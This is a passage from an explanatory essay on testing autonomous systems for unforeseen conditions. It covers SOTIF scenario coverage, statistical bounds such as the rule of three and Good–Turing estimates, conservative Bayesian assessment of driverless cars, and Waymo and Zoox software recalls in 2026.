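where the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the largest change is 0.5, the score is 2. Depending on the condition, the retrained classifier scored 2.7 to 5.0 higher than the original, and 0.5 to 1.7 higher than one retrained on random conditions. The detector gained 1.2 to 5.8 over the original and 0.7 to 2.4 over random retraining.

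The evidence for the detector is thin, however. Langford describes at least ten trials for each method, but the published test statistics for the detector's comparison with random retraining are consistent with only two or three pairs of networks. The retrained networks were also tested under the same types of condition as in training, so the results don't show how they would perform in other conditions, such as snow.

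### New combinations and new kinds of event

Langford calls a raindrop a "known unknown" because the developer knows what it looks like but not how it will affect the network. Enki can find only conditions that the numbers in g can represent. The six numbers for raindrops, brightness and contrast would give a trillion possible conditions if each could take 100 values, but none would include a cracked lens.

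This limit applies to every generator with fixed parameters, though a test with a large blurred raindrop may also cover a splash of mud, which has a similar effect. Some tools, such as DeepRoad, which Langford describes, avoid the handwritten function. DeepRoad uses a neural network that learns from photographs of snowy roads how to make a clear road look snowy. But it needs many real examples, so it can't produce a type of weather that nobody has photographed.

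Besides uncertainty about the physical environment, Cheng (2023), in *Search-Based Software Engineering*, lists conditions unrelated to images, such as trouble in computer networks, including attacks, and components that interact badly after a system reconfigures itself. Enki could in principle search for these too, since it needs only parameters and a record of behaviour, but somebody would first have to write a simulation that includes them.

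Generators are much better at finding new combinations of circumstances that the developers already know about than at finding circumstances that nobody specified. With twenty yes-or-no circumstances, a single test sets all twenty and so covers one setting of each of the 1,140 possible groups of three. A few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all eight settings of every group, 9,120 in total. Few of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied needed more than three events, so such tests could catch many bugs. They would still miss bugs that depend on the order of events or on a circumstance that nobody included.

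### What evidence does ISO 21448 ask for?

Carmakers have to decide when they have searched enough. The standard ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults, such as a broken sensor, but a car can be dangerous without any fault. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a road sign for a car and brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) addresses such hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. In this standard, a triggering condition is the circumstance that sets off the dangerous behaviour. The standard applies to systems that use machine learning, and it covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but not deliberate attacks.

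ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road safety agency, explains these areas based on an earlier version of the standard.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: the car can handle the scenario | Area 2: engineers must change the car or restrict its use |
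| Unknown | Area 4: engineers need not look for these | Area 3: engineers try to discover these |

Engineers look for unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3) through structured brainstorming, simulation, and driving on roads and test tracks. If a road test reveals a new type of scenario, they can try many variations of it in simulation. A scenario moves to area 2 (known unsafe) when they discover it, and to area 1 (known safe) when they have shown that the car can handle it. The experts whom Becker and colleagues interviewed agreed that engineers are unlikely to find every scenario in area 3.

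Becker and colleagues applied the analysis to an imaginary system that steers a car along a motorway and changes lanes. To look beyond their own ideas, they used the categories in a US database of fatal crashes. Such a system may follow the vehicle in front where lane markings are missing. Because the database has categories for erratic driving, the researchers considered what would happen if that vehicle swerved. They found 81 possible triggering conditions in total, 22 of them related to foreseeable misuse. Crash records can therefore suggest events that engineers might forget, but records of human driving are less likely to include mistakes that only a machine would make.

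Since nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios, ISO 21448 calls for evidence that the risk from them is low enough. The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of accidents per kilometre, based on traffic statistics. It then sets validation targets, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, and argues that meeting them satisfies the criterion. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistics-based testing for unknown ones. The standard also allows qualitative criteria, though *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that the standard's examples strongly favour quantitative ones.

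The search continues after release because the standard also requires manufacturers to monitor cars in use, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) recommends making the targets more concrete by setting a separate target for each class of scenario. Engineers can then see which known classes need more testing, but a class that nobody has thought of has no target.

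ISO 21448 does not specify how to generate the scenarios. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on the subject and concluded that scenarios from existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but gives no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. Most of the research concentrated on moving road users and covered roads, roadworks and weather less. The most common approach was to derive scenarios from recorded traffic, which provides realistic situations but few rare ones.

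### Can language models suggest new kinds of event?

A language model has learned from a vast amount of text, so it may suggest events for which no engineer has written a parameter. Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, tested this with ten real twenty-second driving clips. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each clip in five layers: the road, its surroundings, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and the weather and light. They then told the model to create rare and unexpected scenes by changing one layer at a time. It wrote ten versions for each layer of each clip, 500 in all. In one, it added a truck and a mattress to the road.

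To check whether the model was repeating the original clips, Hubert and colleagues converted the descriptions into embeddings and measured how similar each new layer was to the closest real one, with 1 meaning identical. They rejected an earlier measure that used the least similar real scene, because a copy of one real scene could then pass as new. With their own measure, the averages ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. These numbers are hard to interpret because no two descriptions in the experiments scored below 0.7, however different their content.

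The generated descriptions scored higher than the real ones on the researchers' measure of diversity. But this measure compares each description with the least similar one in its set, so one very strange scene can make the whole set look diverse.

At most, this is evidence that a language model can go beyond ten short clips, which is a low bar because engineers already know about many events that do not appear in them. The new scenes also lost some of their ordinary traffic. The average number of moving objects fell from 6.4 to 2.7, partly because the model merged several cars into one entry and partly because it left objects out to focus on the new ones. A mattress on the road is more unusual than another car, but it is easier to avoid when the next lane is empty. A model that adds a new kind of event may therefore lose some of the difficult combinations.

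Converting a scenario into a test must also preserve its details. When Hubert and colleagues used a video generator to produce the scene with the mattress, the truck appeared on the left and overtook the car, although it should have been ahead. They did not test whether any of the generated scenes would make a driving system fail.

Many other generators start from events that someone has already written down. *Txt2Sce* (2025) turns textual reports into simulated scenarios, then changes and recombines their parts. *TrafficAlign* (2026) cites earlier generators that use traffic rules, police reports and accident reports. *PlannerForge* (2026) uses language-model agents to test the software that plans a car's movements. Reports can describe kinds of events that a particular engineer has never considered, and recombining them produces many more variations, but reports are much less useful for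 events that nobody has reported.

The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes studies that measure how varied a set of scenarios is, some by counting clusters of similar scenarios or types of failure, and others by comparing speeds, distances or collision angles. These measures don't show whether a language model's scenarios include anything that engineers had missed. A more direct test would be to give a model only material from before a certain date, then check whether its suggestions include the kinds of incident that driverless cars had afterwards.

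Researchers also use language models to help with the oracle problem. In *Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models*, Gao, Piccinini and Betz (2025) use one to judge whether simulated scenarios are dangerous. They also alter harmless scenarios to make them dangerous. Zheng and colleagues warn against treating such models as trusted oracles and recommend checking their output independently wherever possible.

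*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the warning. It collects 3,000 cases from the car industry in which a car produces unintended driving force, each with an analysis by safety engineers. Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, had to explain the danger and rate the risk from the details of a situation. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models identified nearly all the people at risk. But on a scale from 0 to 1, none scored above 0.20 for describing how the situation would lead to harm, and they often left out critical details of the situation.

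The risk ratings were also poor. The best average F-score, a measure of accuracy that gives each rating equal weight, was 0.261 out of 1. The models put 14.9% of the cases that engineers had judged to need special safety measures in the lowest category, which requires none. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the rate of this serious mistake to 41.0%.

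## What can passed tests tell us about failures not yet seen?

Once software passes all its tests, somebody has to decide whether to release it. Under ISO 21448, a carmaker can base part of that decision on a number of hours driven without hazardous behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on how rare the failures need to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a long run of successes very unlikely, so statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

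(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a surgeon performs a new operation 30 times and no patient dies, the risk of death could still be as high as about 10%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for doctors, recommends the rule to surgeons because they might otherwise take zero deaths as proof of safety.

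To support a claim with 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests must be about 4.6 divided by the claimed failure rate, instead of 3 divided by that rate for 95% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, calculate that a safety system needs 4,600 failure-free demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands, and 46,000 for one per 10,000. Some nuclear protection systems have to meet the second target, and testing can be enough to show that they do.

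Testing can support stronger claims for small programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, states that a claim of one failure in a million requires 4.61 million passed tests. His team's test rig ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so 32 cores would need less than eight minutes. Most of the running time went to the test oracle, which checks the outputs, since the program alone could run about a million cases a second. Testing a learned component would be much slower if a person had to judge its outputs.

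### A billion hours without a failure

Regulators expect no catastrophic flight-control failure during the entire working life of all airliners of one type. Engineers usually translate this as at most one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years of testing on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand.

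In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argue that no statistical method avoids this problem. They consider the obvious ways to shorten the test.

One approach is to plot how a program's reliability improves as people repair its bugs, then extend the line. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extending the line suggests that the program would be reliable enough for a flight control system after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even if the trend continued perfectly.

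Another option is to run the tests faster than real time, which can work for a system that acts rarely. If it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can cover more than a million years of use. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

Butler and Finelli do not rule out software this reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite control and monitoring systems with an estimated 4 failures per 100 million hours in functions that might affect safety. However, that evidence came from long use, and a regulator has to decide whether to approve a system before it carries passengers.

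### Redundant versions

Engineers protect hardware by installing spares. They could do the same for software by having three teams write the same program separately and letting the majority decide each output. If each version fails on a fraction p of inputs and the failures are independent, at least two fail together with a probability of about 3p². With p at one in a million and one input a second, the system would fail with a probability of

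3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸ per hour

If independence holds, this requires relatively little testing, because a few million passed tests are enough to show that p is one in a million. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the probability of failure anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour.

In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them, but versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. Learned models can share weaknesses too. For example, pictures chosen to fool one image classifier also fooled newer ones of different design.

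Showing that a team's own three versions are independent takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, the system should fail about three times in ten billion hours. But suppose two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the team would believe the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is.

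Redundancy may still make a system safer. What testing can't support is the very small number that comes from multiplying the failure rates.

### How many miles must a driverless car drive?

Fatal crashes are more common than the failures airliner designers worry about, but still rare. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no worse:

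n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. If their death rate were about the same as for human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Less serious harms are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, so fewer than two million crash-free miles would show that the cars' rate of such crashes is no higher.

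In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year estimate silly because nobody has to stop at 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place. This seems right, because a fleet of 100,000 cars could provide the evidence only by exposing the public to the risk being assessed.

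### Estimating the probability of something new

The rule of three deals with an event that somebody has already named, such as a fatal crash. For unforeseen conditions, we want the total probability of every kind of event that hasn't happened yet, which statisticians call the missing mass. The standard estimate is

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where n is the number of trials and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so it is known as the Good–Turing estimate.

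It works because each of the n trials can be left out in turn and compared with the rest. A trial would have come as a surprise if none of the others contains an event of the same kind. This is true of exactly f₁ trials, so the share of surprises is f₁/n.

Suppose an assistant that books train tickets has completed 10,000 test runs, and 12 kinds of behaviour occurred only once. The chance that the next run shows a new kind of behaviour is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. At that rate, one would turn up after about 830 more runs.

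For the same test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/10,000, or 0.03%, on the probability of any particular behaviour that did not occur. The missing mass can be four times as large because it is the combined probability of many such behaviours, each of which may be far too rare to worry about separately.

Most new behaviours will be harmless, so the estimate tends to overstate the chance of a new kind of failure. It leaves out failures of kinds already seen. It also depends on how finely the testers divide behaviour into kinds. If they record only "ticket booked" and "no ticket booked", they will soon have seen both many times, and the estimate will be zero.

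### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many species they have missed when they catch insects in a rainforest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing. Each generated input corresponds to an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashes.

He ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used library for reading JPEG images. After 12 hours it had generated 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to 95/124,800,000, or about 0.8 in a million. The program had not crashed, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also estimated upper limits on the probability that the next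 input would cause a crash.

The time since the last discovery, which an engineer might use in place of such an estimate, is a poor guide to progress. At 12 hours the last new path had been found 18 minutes earlier, and at 24 hours it had been found 31 seconds earlier, even though discoveries had become much rarer.

Böhme also used an estimate of the total number of paths the fuzzer could ever reach:

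total ≈ paths found + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 12 hours this suggested that the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths, and at 24 hours 98%. He let it run for a week, by which time it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. Measured against that total, the true shares were about 91% and 94%, so the estimate was too gloomy at 12 hours and too cheerful at 24.

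In a larger test, he ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. The estimated probability of finding a new path differed between programs by several powers of ten but stayed within one power of ten for campaigns on the same program. The estimate is therefore repeatable, though campaigns with the same fuzzer could all share the same error. The estimated total number of paths came within 10% of its 100-hour value in the first 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two, but it could have stabilized at a wrong value.

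One problem was that AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds later ones from them, which changes the probabilities during the test. In one campaign on the JPEG library, the number of paths discovered levelled off at about 2,000, and an engineer who stopped on the second day would have thought the search nearly complete. After some 65 hours, the count suddenly rose to 2,500.

An engineer can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. The computer scientist John Rushby argued in 1992 that software has no such continuity, so the tests a program passes reveal little about how it handles other inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that an estimate of this kind does not need continuity, because it uses only the rate at which new behaviour has been appearing. He accepts another limit, that the guarantee covers only the kinds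 of failure the test oracle can recognise, so a program that showed the wrong photograph without raising an error would pass.

The reply to Rushby holds for inputs that come from the same fuzzer. Some image formats begin with a fixed "magic number", and a program rejects any file without it. If the number is four bytes long, a fuzzer that guesses at random gets it right about once in 4.3 billion tries. The code that runs after the check contributes almost nothing to the fuzzer's missing mass, even though every genuine image reaches it.

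### The 2026 bound on what users will meet

Letting users do the sampling avoids this problem. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, July 2026) proposes this for software in beta testing, when a limited group of people tries it before release. Each sample is a user's encounter with a defect. The paper's upper bound on the probability that the next user meets a previously unseen defect is s/n, where n is the number of encounters and s is the number of defects that occurred exactly once.

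This is the Good–Turing estimate again, and it is an upper bound only on average. The estimate comes from removing each trial from the record in turn and comparing it with the n − 1 others, so it estimates the missing mass after n − 1 trials, which is slightly more than remains after n.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the bound on simulated software with 20 equally common defects.

| Encounters | Average bound | Average true probability | Samples in which the bound held |
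| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

The averages are very close, but a developer has only one sample, and with 25 or 50 encounters the bound was too low almost half the time. The 89% in the next row comes almost entirely from samples in which all 20 defects had already appeared, so there was nothing left to bound. In nearly all the other samples, where a defect remained unseen, the bound was too low. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a developer can use known inequalities to add a margin for sampling error. A careful developer would have to, and the bound would then be considerably looser.

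The method also requires counts of how many users each defect affects. Public bug trackers don't provide these, because most people don't report defects and most defects are listed only once, however many users they affect. Software that reports its own crashes can provide the counts, but it misses silent failures. The bound also gives a crash on the sign-in screen the same weight as a misplaced icon if both affect the same number of people.

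Some defects stay hidden until developers repair another one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare the first defect to a closed door and argue that their bound covers whatever lies behind it, because no more users can reach the hidden defects than reach the door. This holds only until the first defect is repaired. Suppose a crash at sign-in stops 30% of beta testers, and two thirds of them would otherwise have hit a second crash. The first crash occurs many times, so it adds nothing to s. Once developers repair it, 20% of users will meet a defect that nobody has seen, however small s/n was. They do say that each estimate is valid only for the software as it stands, but before a release developers usually repair the defects they find.

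### Why the missing mass can't always be learned

The bound is meant to be cautious, not exact. Settling for this is reasonable because Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the missing mass accurately in relative terms for every possible distribution.

Relative error matters because safety targets are so small. If the true missing mass is one in a billion and the estimate is one in a million, the absolute error is tiny, but the estimate is a thousand times too high. The Good–Turing estimate is zero whenever nothing has occurred exactly once, and zero is 100% too low if anything remains to be found.

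The theorem states that there is a positive number ε and an endless series of growing sample sizes n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on with the following property. For every method of estimation there is some distribution for which, at every one of those sample sizes,

P(|estimate / true missing mass − 1| > ε) > ε

More data therefore can't remove the relative error for all distributions. The proof uses an ε of only 0.0001, which may not be the largest value that works, so it rules out perfect learning but doesn't show that errors have to be large.

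Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2018) give a simpler proof in *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* and recall a condition under which Good–Turing does succeed. Roughly, the probabilities of rarer and rarer kinds have to shrink regularly, close to a power law. An engineer can check whether the common kinds follow this pattern, but the condition concerns the rarest ones, most of which she hasn't seen.

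### When use changes

All these calculations assume that future use follows the operational profile of the tests, meaning that each situation keeps the same probability. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that their method needs no operational profile. Nobody has to write one down, but the beta testers still supply one by using the software. The result therefore applies to later users only if they behave as the beta testers did, and people who volunteer to try unfinished software may not be typical.

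Moving a driverless car to a new city can break the assumption that test conditions match those in use, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the car never crashes on dry roads but crashes once every 1,000 miles in snow. After a million crash-free miles in a desert city, the rule of three gives an upper limit of three crashes per million miles, but that limit applies only to similar driving conditions. In a city where 5% of driving is in snow, the car would crash about 50 times per million miles.

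A software update changes the probability of failure in each situation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. According to Littlewood and Strigini, Britain's nuclear industry treats any changed program as a new one whose reliability must be demonstrated again, since the latest repair may have introduced a new fault. Developers of driverless cars could hardly follow that rule. If they updated Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars every week, each version would drive about 420,000 miles. A week without a death would show only that the cars cause at most seven deaths per million miles, about 650 times the rate for human drivers.

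Software that keeps learning in use is a harder case because it may have no fixed version to test. Retraining can also change how a model handles rare inputs without changing its ordinary test score, as it did for the 50 copies of one image classifier. Some products alter their own operational profile. Littlewood and Strigini note that office software often changes how people work, so the conditions of use change even if the program doesn't.

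Strigini agrees that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong, but he still defends the calculations as a check on overconfidence. If a company has driven too few miles to support its claim even when every mile counts as relevant, it has certainly driven too few when conditions change.

### Adding what engineers knew beforehand

The rule of three leaves out anything known about a car before its first mile. In practice, a company has simulations, design reviews and perhaps proofs about some components. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence in a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and update those probabilities as results come in.

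Choosing the prior is difficult, and the conclusion depends heavily on it when the data contain no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs she can justify instead of a full prior, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

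*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied this to the RAND problem. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. She wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The least favourable prior puts 90% probability on the car being exactly 100 times safer and 10% on it being only just less safe than a human driver.

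The odds in favour of the safer car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence needs odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Each mile without a death makes the safer car slightly more likely. The number of miles required is

n = ln(19/9) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 69 million

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. An assessor who starts only 10% confident has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

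Zhao and colleagues extended the method to new software versions and new cities. The assessor must also state how confident she is that the software is no more dangerous after such a change than before it.

| What the assessor believes | Further miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| *Before any road testing:* 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | 69 million |
| 10% confident of the same | 476 million |
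| *After those first 69 million miles and an update:* certain that the new version is no worse | none |
| 99% confident that it is no worse | 19 million |
| 80% confident that it is no worse | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the updated car needs more than twice as many miles as the original did. This counterintuitive result follows from the assessor's beliefs. The remaining 20% covers the case where the old version was almost perfect and the new one falls just short of the requirement. No number of miles driven by the old version can make this case less likely, and a better record makes it more likely. The assessor may also lack independent grounds for trusting the new version, such as the 90% confidence she began with in the old one.

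Conservative Bayesian inference therefore quantifies the effect of a change in conditions, which the rule of three can't do. But the result depends on a judgment about how similar the new conditions are to the old ones, and that judgment is least reliable for unforeseen conditions. For example, an engineer who had not thought of snow might have been 99% confident about the new city.

The starting confidence needs support too. Strigini, one of the method's developers, says that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this starting confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, with no learned parts, that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a subsystem by conventional means, and if it catches most dangerous failures, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. Zhao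 and colleagues call this a first approximation, because updating the learned parts also changes the failures that the subsystem has to catch.

Testing also cannot support a stronger claim than the assessor's starting beliefs allow. If she can justify only some confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, no amount of safe driving will support a claim that it is 200 times safer. Deaths during testing increase the required distance more than they do in classical statistics. With 43 deaths, a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers would require 79 billion miles of driving, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

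Caution in the wrong place can make a claim too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior depends on the question, so a prior chosen for an upper limit on the failure rate can give an overly optimistic answer about the average rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a similar problem in how companies record failures. They consider a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car's planned movement and can fail either by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger.

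A monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. As long as it never fails, it makes no difference whether the log would have recorded the type of failure. If it then intervenes once needlessly, an assessor whose log says only "one failure" can regain her confidence after enough further successes. If the log gives the type, and she has no evidence about how often each type occurs, she may never regain it. For all she knows, a good monitor fails only by missing dangers, in which case a needless intervention proves that this monitor isn't good. The less detailed log hides this doubt but doesn't resolve it. She can regain her confidence even with the detailed log if she has evidence that a good monitor sometimes makes both mistakes.

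Salako and Muhammad still assume a stable operational profile and independent decisions, and they admit this is approximate at best, since one moment of driving resembles the next. They also describe related work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a developer starts with a small fleet and claims only that it will probably get through a limited period without a failure. If it does, the record supports a more confident prediction for the next period, and the developer can add cars. This keeps the risk small while little is known, although each prediction still assumes the next period will be like the last.

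## Does repairing each failure after it happens make a system robust?

Some failures of a driverless car will first appear on public roads, however long the company tests it. The company can then find the cause of each failure, fix it and send new software to every car. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, did this several times in 2026. It had to describe the defects to the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so outsiders can see what went wrong and whether the repairs worked.

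These descriptions are recall reports. In a recall, a manufacturer formally declares that a product has a safety defect and commits to supplying a remedy. Waymo owns all its cars and can change their software itself, so it can carry out a recall without taking any of them off the road.

### Waymo's recalls in 2026

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept driving. That same day, Waymo barred its 3,791 driverless cars from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This restriction made the cars less likely to reach a flooded road but didn't change how they would respond to one. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

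Closed freeway lanes caused trouble for much longer. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. In the table, events up to June come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Events from October onwards come mainly from two accounts of a later recall notice, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

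| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix, past signs that closed the ramps |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of 3,871 cars; freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
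| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes closed off with cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 cars |

Waymo tried three times to fix the problem, and its cars entered construction zones again after each attempt. The June update improved the cars' recognition of these zones, gave the zones more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake.

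The evidence against the November update is weaker because it depends on the date of the entries. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, the day before the update. If this is the event that Rivers dates to 9 November, it is not evidence about the update. But the recall notice, as quoted by Wilkins, says the three later entries happened a few days after the update, so there were probably two separate events.

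California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted because the entries had continued despite earlier corrections and restrictions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market, an interim remedy that, as with the floods, avoided the situation. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company was still working on a full remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

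Waymo described 13 entries for April and May and at least 11 for the 40 days from 1 October. These counts can't show how much the repairs helped, because nobody outside the company knows how many closures its cars passed correctly in either period. The June update may have prevented many entries, but it did not prevent them all.

One reason may be that "closed lane" covers several situations. Signs at a ramp marked the closure in Phoenix, and cones beside the lane marked it in the Bay Area. In November, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which police cars with flashing lights weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first rolling roadblock confused him, but he stayed behind the police anyway. A driver who has never seen one can work out what the police want, but better recognition of cones would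 not help a car do that.

Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, for intersections where a person directs traffic. A car had been following an officer's signals when something briefly hid the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed the update on 6 November.

### School buses and smoke

The recall for manually directed traffic resembles an earlier one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again too soon. Rivers describes the 2026 defect similarly, as a failure to stay stopped for a police officer. If that description is right, the repair for buses left a similar mistake in place for officers.

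The bus repair may not have worked well. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025, but school buses in Austin were involved in further incidents on 12 and 14 January, which the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair.

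Even a fairly effective repair could leave most of the known incidents in the later period, because the regulator's investigation began only a month before the repair and continued for almost a year after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If later changes solved the problem, repeated repair eventually worked, but only after several months of further incidents.

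Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, also recalled its cars after an empty one came upon thick smoke in Las Vegas on 20 June. The smoke hid a fire scene where nobody had yet put out cones. Quartz (2026) reports that the car braked sharply and stopped, and that a remote employee backed it out, which let firefighters close two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox searched its records and found no other event of this kind, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, but it still recalled all 105 of its cars and updated the software to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

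Zoox responded quickly and thoroughly, and may well have solved the problem of smoke, but we can infer little from its response about the next surprise. In the Good–Turing estimate, kinds of event seen exactly once are the evidence that other kinds remain unseen, and Zoox's smoke failure is one of these. A handful of recalls is too few to quantify what remains unseen.

### How much risk does each repair remove?

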